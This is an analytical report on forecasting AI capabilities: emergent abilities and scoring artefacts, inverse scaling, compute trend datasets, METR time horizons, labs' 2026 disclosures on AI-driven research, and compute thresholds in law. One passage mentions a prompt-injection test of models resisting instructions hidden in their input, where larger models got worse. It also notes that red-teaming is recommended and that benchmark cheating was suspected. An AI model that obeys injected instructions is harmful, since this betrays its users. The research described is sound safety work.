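Ganguli and colleagues took three examples from published results. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 8 percent, and the full 175-billion-parameter model scored 80 percent. On the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 percent, while the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

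These gains are real, but some are weaker evidence than others that abilities appear suddenly. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the Gopher family has none between 7.1 and 280 billion, so nobody knows how steeply performance rises within those ranges. The Google models are the most closely spaced in size and show the smallest jump.

The Anthropic team didn't know when or why such jumps in ability happen. In its experience, they occurred in a minority of tasks but weren't especially rare.

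### The recidivism experiment

A developer can also miss an ability because nobody has tried it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. For a more troubling example, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They chose this task because they thought nobody should use a language model for it.

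The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica had used the data to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime within two years. It found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. The Anthropic team gave its models a short description of each defendant, with sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would reoffend. Each prompt began with 50 examples with the answers included, less than 1 percent of the data. A second version of the prompt also stated the defendant's race.

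| | Accuracy | False positive rate for Black defendants, as a multiple of the rate for white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| Largest language model (52 billion parameters), race left out | 63% | 1.50 |
| Largest language model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

A false positive here is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they don't. A ratio of 1 would mean that the program made this mistake equally often for both groups. With race included, the language model was less fair than COMPAS by this measure, but it had a lower false positive rate for both groups. Its rates were about 30 percent for Black defendants and 12.6 percent for white defendants, compared with 45 and 24 percent for COMPAS. Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives 2.4, so one of the printed figures is probably slightly off. The language model's overall accuracy was lower than that of COMPAS, so it must have missed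 more of the people who did reoffend.

Ganguli and colleagues attached heavy caveats to these numbers, because crime datasets contain measurement errors and no program can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Their main point was that the models could do the task at all, though nobody had built them to assess defendants. A company could have released one without finding out that it assessed defendants about as well as a commercial product, with a similar bias.

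The experiment is good evidence of hidden abilities, but it doesn't show a sudden jump. Accuracy rose with model size, and the racial disparity grew smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. Toxic language also increased smoothly with size in another of the team's tests. Some harms therefore follow trends that a developer could extrapolate, if someone thinks to measure them.

### What Anthropic recommended

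The Anthropic team expected more and more companies to release large models despite these uncertainties. Besides asking for more academic computing, Ganguli and colleagues made four main recommendations:

- Developers should "red team" their models, meaning that people deliberately try to make them misbehave before release, and should publish their methods. They could also pay prizes to outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a system.
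- Funders should support tools that search for unknown abilities, as well as fixed tests of known ones.
- Companies should experiment with outside oversight, such as a body that can publicly censure them or board members who represent civil society. Governments should explore regulation and support independent audits.
- Researchers should study the jumps systematically, to learn how common they are and whether anything gives warning of them.

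The last recommendation started the longest argument.

### Emergent abilities

In June 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities. On a chart, the score stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. This is a selection from their list, with the scale at which each ability appeared:

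| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving math word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
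| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows results on a test called Word in Context. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's basic design. They suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google later got above chance with PaLM, which was simply bigger and had no such redesign. An expert who concluded from GPT-3's score that this kind of model couldn't do the task would have been wrong.

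The scales in the table depend on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored close to chance while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, less than half the size of either, did better. They thought better training data and changes in design might explain the difference. An official can infer from emergence, in their sense, that a large model may surprise people, but not the size at which it might do so.

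They also raised the objection, which others would soon develop, that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady improvement. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that loss had been improving even in small models whose scores were stuck near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because scores also jumped on tasks that only required choosing between categories.

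### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford took the objection much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the models were improving smoothly, and that researchers had produced the apparent jumps by scoring answers as either entirely right or entirely wrong.

Their argument is easiest to see with arithmetic. Take a sum whose answer has five digits, and suppose that a model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

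whole-answer accuracy = (per-digit accuracy)^5.

Suppose also that the loss on each digit halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger, starting from 1.6. Per-digit accuracy is e^(−loss), which gives:

| Relative model size | Loss per digit | Digits right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
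| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The "digits right" column changes gradually, but in the last column the two smallest models look incapable and the largest looks competent. If a lab had trained only the first, second and fifth models, its chart of that last column would show a flat line and then a jump from 1.8 to 61 percent.

A small test makes the effect worse. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero.

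By the same formula, GPT-3's tenfold improvement on three-digit sums is smaller, though still big, when measured per digit. If the answer is three independent digits, getting 8 percent of whole answers right corresponds to getting 43 percent of digits right, and 80 percent corresponds to 93 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to customers. On two arithmetic tasks, the jumps disappeared when they scored each answer by the number of changes needed to correct it. With a larger test, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities people had identified appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they produced jumps in image recognition, where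 nobody had reported any. Small networks that were steadily getting better at reading handwritten digits appeared to improve abruptly when the researchers counted only sets in which every digit was right.

The arithmetic results are convincing. The 92 percent figure is weaker than it sounds, because exact match and multiple choice are also two of the most common ways to score a language model. The paper cautions against reading it as a claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. The publicity was bolder, with Stanford HAI reporting Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps put this particular worry about AI "to bed."

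### Jumps that remain

Jason Wei replied on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is no more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the score people care about, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He also gave the counterexample of a task of converting text from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size.

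In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

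The team then rescored the exam questions with measures that give partial credit, and the threshold was still there. It was clearest in the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It was less clear in the Brier score, which measures how far all the model's probabilities are from the truth, because that score had been improving before the threshold too. The researchers discounted this earlier improvement because a model that stops guessing wildly and gives all four options equal probability gets a better Brier score without getting more answers right.

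This finding helps forecasters because loss is predictable, so they could use a known loss threshold to predict when an ability would appear. But researchers found this threshold only by training models that passed it. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the team's text and how the team split it into tokens, so other labs can't apply it directly to their own models.

Chance may also affect which abilities a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, a smooth average over many training runs could hide that each model either learns the skill or doesn't. For a lab that can afford only one full-size run, the result would then depend partly on chance.

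*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training. Researchers still don't know which changes in behavior reflect a real change in how a model works.

### Tasks that get worse

Scores on some tasks fall as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of the 99 entries, 11 won a prize, all in the lowest category.

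The winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, and larger models more often correct the typo. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to answer a question that depends on the new value. The organizers attribute both failures to larger models relying more on patterns from their training text and less on the prompt. In other tasks, the models seemed to answer an easier question that resembled the real one, copy bad reasoning from their training text, or follow misleading examples in the prompt.

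The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants were looking for it. It does show that trends in either direction can reverse as models grow. On several of the winning tasks, scores fell with size and then recovered in Google's largest PaLM models. On a prompt injection task, which required the model to ignore instructions hidden in its input text, scores improved at first and then got worse. An official who extended the early trend would have expected larger models to be safer against this kind of attack.

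### Forecasting scores before training

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, came closest to the systematic study that Anthropic had requested. They checked published results on 46 tasks to see whether scores improved along a predictable line as loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Jumps were only one of these five patterns, so the result doesn't mean that 61 percent of abilities emerge suddenly.

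The patterns also sometimes differed between studies. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, where three showed a different trend. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used some of the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 5 percent, while a larger model gives them 20 and 25 percent. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model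 gets the question wrong and the small one gets it right.

The researchers measured how much this matters on a set of school science questions. For about 90 percent of the questions, the correlation between training compute and the probability of the right answer was above 0.75. When they compared the right answer only with the other answer choices, the correlation was that high for only 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score, which had removed jumps in the 2023 study, didn't restore the relationship, so a forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

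More recent studies are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss, and gets good results on several popular tests. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the prompt to the formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a trained neural network. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. However, it extends a model's earlier scores, so a lab can't use it before a training run has begun.

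These results don't necessarily contradict the pessimistic ones. A lab that uses one recipe for all its models removes much of the variation that Lourie and colleagues found between studies, and performance on popular benchmarks may be easier to predict than performance on most tasks.

The most useful study for an outsider is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers estimated the score a developer could reasonably hope to reach with a given amount of training compute, after later fine-tuning. Using thousands of openly available models, they drew a curve that only the top 2 percent of models at each level of compute should beat. At 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, the curve gives 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on a set of hard math problems.

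They then checked each curve against models released over the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve because developers were getting better performance from the same compute. The test covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so it provides little evidence of how well the curves would predict the performance of larger models.

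| Quantity | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | From models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute | Almost exact |
| Best attainable scores on four benchmarks | Three months, at familiar levels of compute | Within about 2 points of the expected share |
| Best attainable score in mathematics | Three months, at familiar levels of compute | Too low |
| Abilities that nobody has tested | No forecast | No forecast |

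### What this means for early warning

Both sides of the dispute over emergence accept that loss falls smoothly and that pass-or-fail scores can jump. They disagree only about whether anything changes suddenly inside the model. An official worried about cyberattacks cares mostly about pass or fail, because an attack program that is 90 percent correct may not work at all. For that official, a jump in the score means attackers can suddenly do more, even if the jump comes from how the test is scored.

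The Stanford argument is valuable because it suggests where to look for warning signs. In the worked example above, the second-smallest model gets under 2 percent of answers right but 45 percent of digits. An official who sees only the score for whole answers has no reason to act, even though the digit score shows that larger models can be expected to get more whole answers right. Governments that test models could ask developers for partial scores, such as how many steps of a task a model completes, and for results from smaller versions or earlier stages of training.

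They could also ask how many attempts a score of zero is based on. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Such low rates matter because an attacker who can run a model thousands of times may need only one success.

None of this helps find an ability that nobody has thought to test, because even a smoother metric needs a task to measure. The recidivism experiment illustrated this problem. The only remedies available for such abilities are the ones Ganguli and colleagues proposed in 2022, which amount to searching each new model as widely as possible before release and continuing afterward.

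The dispute could also affect legal liability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that liability for damage depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, and argues that harm should count as foreseeable if any available and diligent method could have predicted it, even if the system's designers did not. By that standard, a developer whose model suddenly passed a test for a dangerous ability would have a weaker excuse if partial scores from its smaller models had been rising.

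## How trend measurement passed to independent groups

Forecasting what a new model can do requires up-to-date data on compute and performance, which OpenAI had stopped publishing by 2022. The last update to its compute series, in November 2019, added only systems from before 2012.

The efficiency series lasted an even shorter time. OpenAI opened its public tracker of efficiency records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), in April 2020. The last change came on 1 June, seven weeks later. The tables list no system newer than EfficientNet, from May 2019. They also contain an uncorrected error. The compute needed to match ResNet-50 falls from 17 to 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a 23-fold drop, but the next column shows a tenfold drop.

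OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, so outsiders then had to guess the figure to add the company's best model to the old compute chart.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The departures of OpenAI staff to Anthropic are a better explanation for why nobody revived the measurement work than for why it stopped. The tracker's updates ended almost seven months before OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, and Girish Sastry, who had led the 2019 addendum, didn't go to Anthropic.

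Commercial secrecy explains why OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's training compute, but not why it didn't update its chart of compute trends in 2020. It published GPT-3's compute that year and could have kept charting other labs' systems without revealing anything about its own.

The remaining explanation, a change of priorities, fits 2020 best, though this is a guess from the timing. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the efficiency study, was also first author of the GPT-3 paper, which came out within days of the tracker's last change. His colleagues were busy with scaling laws, which were more useful to a lab planning its next model than a chart of old results. At Anthropic, the former OpenAI staff extended the old compute data once, to show how far academia had fallen behind, but they didn't resume regular updates.

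### The recount

Researchers outside the labs had already started this work. In 2021 Lennart Heim, then on a summer fellowship with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, wrote *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series of posts on measuring, forecasting and governing compute. He then worked with Jaime Sevilla and others on the larger dataset that appeared in February 2022. The handover was friendly, since Sevilla and colleagues thank Hernandez, Sastry and Clark, as well as Lyzhov, who had argued that OpenAI's trend was over.

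The researchers collected 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original chart. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on earlier work. It also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Papers from 2020 onward hadn't had time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgment. Unlike OpenAI, they didn't require a system to have used a lot of compute, but they dropped a handful that had used very little for their time, including programs for poker and hide-and-seek.

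The researchers estimated compute using OpenAI's two methods. When they applied both to the same paper, the estimates differed by up to a factor of about two. They therefore multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 and refitted the trend on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, which gave a range for each doubling time.

| Era | Systems | Doubling time | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
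| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The third era begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, when companies started paying for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the trend. This era is the shakiest part of the paper, because the researchers first picked the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff that gave the same selection. They say they aren't confident in the distinction.

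### From 3.4 months to about six

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line through their 31 systems from the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is within that range, so having only 15 systems wasn't the main reason for it.

The next step is to add the years up to February 2022, which raises the doubling time to 5.7 months. The longer period is enough to account for the difference. But the later years on their own give 4.5 months, so neither half of the record shows growth as slow as the whole:

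| Period | All systems | Ordinary systems | Large-scale systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012–December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from 2015) |
| December 2017–February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Both together | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from 2015) |

A single line through the whole decade comes out flatter because it has to cross a drop between the two separate lines. The line for all systems reaches 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, and the line for the later years starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. DeepMind's Go programs had raised the end of the first line. AlphaGo Master, of January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, while most of the notable systems that followed used ordinary amounts of compute.

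Sevilla and colleagues favored the explanation that OpenAI had mixed two trends, a steady one for ordinary systems and a separate one for a few very expensive ones. The ordinary systems support this because their compute grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2017. But that compute doubled every 5.7 months over the full period and about every 4.3 months within each half, so it dropped at the end of 2017 even with the Go programs excluded. Mixing the two trends therefore explains at most part of the gap.

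The results by field give another reason to distrust OpenAI's end point. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language. The last two systems on OpenAI's chart both played games, and the range of estimates for games was so wide that the researchers couldn't rule out a decline.

OpenAI's figure was a fair description of the compute-intensive results of 2012 to 2017 but a bad forecast of the next four years. Anyone forecasting in 2022 would have done better to assume a doubling time of about six months for a typical notable system and a longer, though much less certain, one for the largest systems.

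### How Epoch AI estimates what companies don't publish

Sevilla and several of his co-authors turned the project into a nonprofit, Epoch AI, in 2022. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla, its director, calls the compute paper the organization's most cited work and describes its current operation as open-source intelligence on AI models, hardware and supercomputers. The model database records who trained each system and when, along with its parameters, data and training compute if anyone can estimate them. The researchers write down how they reached each figure so that others can correct it.

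For a secret model they look for the hardware. GPT-4 is the best-known case. Leaks in 2023 had OpenAI training it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip has a rated speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and the leaks implied that OpenAI got about a third of that:

25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × ⅓ ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Independent researchers can use leaked training details to estimate the compute behind OpenAI's models with the GPU-time method that OpenAI itself used in 2018. Without a leak, they can compare a model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. This method is much weaker, because a lab with better algorithms will appear to have used more compute than it did. The resulting estimates are also useless for studying how compute affects scores, because they are derived from the scores.

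Epoch labels its entries confident, likely or speculative, meaning they are accurate to within roughly a factor of 3, 10 or 30, respectively. Errors like these matter much less for a long trend than for the size of one particular model. Ten years of six-month doublings is 20 doublings, and a threefold error at one end adds or removes about 1.6 of them, so the estimated doubling time would still be between 5.6 and 6.5 months.

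### Who pays for independence

Epoch AI publishes a list of its donors. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of it in one grant in October 2026. Its donations make up about 96 percent of the total value of listed donations with a stated amount. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI, but it funds a great deal of work on the dangers of AI, and an organization with one dominant donor has an obvious reason to avoid displeasing that donor.

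The field is closely connected, even among Epoch's smaller donors. Girish Sastry gave $100,000 for robotics research, and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, gave $600,000. Epoch has also worked for or with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks. It argues that these stocks will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that Epoch makes money when investors believe AI is advancing quickly, and its charts help them judge whether it is.

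The worst dispute was over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps private so they won't end up in training data. OpenAI commissioned it and was the only AI company with access. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25 percent, far above any earlier model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for them, because Epoch had told only those who asked.

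Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and it scored about 10 percent. People had good reason to wonder about cheating, but the result doesn't prove it, since the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably had less computing time for each problem. Sevilla called the disclosure policy a mistake and conceded that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in its scores. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer all companies equal access and name the funders at release. The two organizations still work together, and in 2026 OpenAI appears on Epoch's list again, for an audit of the FrontierMath data and software to check answers to unsolved problems.

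Epoch's compute estimates are less vulnerable to this problem because critics can redo the GPT-4 calculation with simple arithmetic, whereas they can't inspect a private test.

### Time horizons and the Capabilities Index

Compute is still only an input, and two newer series try to measure ability directly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve:

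chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^β)

Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours or can be trusted with a 12-hour job. If β is 1, the same model would complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours and points out that the growth looks exponential at 80 percent reliability too.

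This is the kind of number Hernandez wanted in 2020, because an official can understand "a day's work" without knowing what a benchmark is. METR's first dataset showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its test set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tasks. At a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is more than eight months of progress. The test set can also lack tasks hard enough for the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could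 manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure.

Epoch's Capabilities Index gets around the problem of worn-out tests by joining many of them together. It grew out of the single capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

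If two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and their difficulties are 0 and 2, a model that scores 73 percent on the easier one has a capability of 1, and a model that scores 50 percent on the harder one has a capability of 2. The second model is more capable despite its lower score. The difficulties come from models that took both tests, and the index can link benchmarks from different years as long as enough models overlap. But the units have no everyday meaning, and a lab that trains its models to do well on popular benchmarks will also rise on the index.

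### The labs start publishing again

In 2026 the labs began releasing measurements of themselves again, this time of how much of their research AI was doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure activity, which can be high even when agents are pursuing a bad idea. OpenAI acknowledged this and added that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

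Anthropic followed on 17 September with an estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses a scale Epoch devised, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic rated none of the work fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned its level on the scale.

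Claude was therefore grading Claude's work. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, as pass-or-fail scores can. By August, over 90 percent of the work had reached the level where AI "collaborates" or higher, so many tasks may have needed only a small improvement to count as led by AI. The figure is still useful, particularly if Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same method, but it doesn't show that research is going 26 percent faster.

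Researchers also debated how much faster research was going. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic got done, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the next step, Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. The post puts the requirement far lower, at staff working about five times as fast. Anthropic's published numbers were not enough for an outsider to tell which side was right.

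Pretraining loss, the most familiar measure, was the last to return. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time, going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, who had fitted the scaling laws at OpenAI, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the exchange but had reservations about using loss as a limit, because pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains later from reinforcement learning.

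### What only the labs can see

Outsiders can estimate training compute and test any model on sale, but they can't see unreleased models, failed experiments or how a company divides its chips. This information matters more as AI does more of the research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

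Some of what the labs have released shows how much is normally hidden. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing they used in the affected training work fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips and made up about 85 percent of the drop, so the change would have been almost invisible in the company's total use of computing. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it had counted work that served both safety and capabilities as capabilities.

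Anthropic said it published because it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company still chose the measures, the sample week and when to publish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access like that of its own risk-assessment staff.

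METR got an early version of this access. For about 11 weeks up to late October, it studied internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's own help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes donations, and it refuses payment from the labs but accepts access to their models and free computing to run them.

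Anthropic's power to redact anything that wasn't already public limited METR's independence here more than money did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say roughly where the gaps were. In 2025 Sevilla had hesitated to test unreleased models for fear that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.

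## From measured compute to compute thresholds in law

METR could see Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic agreed. Governments can require disclosure, but they need a rule for deciding which developers must comply. Since 2023 most have based that rule on training compute, the quantity that Amodei and Hernandez charted in 2018.

### Where the numbers came from

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in a policy paper before it appeared in an official text. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed safety standards for general-purpose models that might be able to cause serious harm. Its co-authors included Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Jess Whittlestone, who had written the 2021 monitoring proposal with Clark. An appendix discusses how a law could define such models. One simple option is to cover every model trained with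 more than a certain amount of compute, and the appendix gives 10^26 FLOP as an example. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the same number.

The match is suggestive, but the order cites no research, and officials could have reached 10^26 on their own. That is the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, which outside estimates put at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A government that wanted to prepare for the next generation of models without regulating any existing one would naturally have picked it. The EU's threshold, 10^25, is the first power of ten below GPT-4's training compute.

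*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest case for regulating AI through compute. It was published in February 2024, after Biden's order and two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so it could influence only later laws, not either one's compute threshold. Its first two authors, who were now arguing for regulating compute, had both measured it themselves, Girish Sastry for OpenAI's 2019 addendum and Lennart Heim for the larger dataset of 2022. Brundage was also a co-author.

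The influence of Biden's order on state laws is better documented. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to the order. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, from the law firm McDermott, notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. The order set 10^26 as a placeholder until the Commerce Department defined the conditions itself. The department hadn't finished by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Three states have since put the 10^26 threshold into law.

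In Europe, the research's influence is clearer in the methods for counting compute than in the threshold number. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training compute from either the hardware used or the model's design, the same two methods as in *AI and Compute*. For a transformer, the guidelines use the formula from the 2020 scaling-laws paper, 6 × parameters × tokens. Both methods were standard practice by 2025, so EU officials may have adopted them without reading OpenAI's work, but the research still gave them a workable way to apply a threshold.

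Lab staff have also asked for thresholds directly. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of models "above a threshold of compute". The essay describes scaling laws as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. The 2020 scaling-laws paper he co-wrote predicted only that loss would fall slowly.

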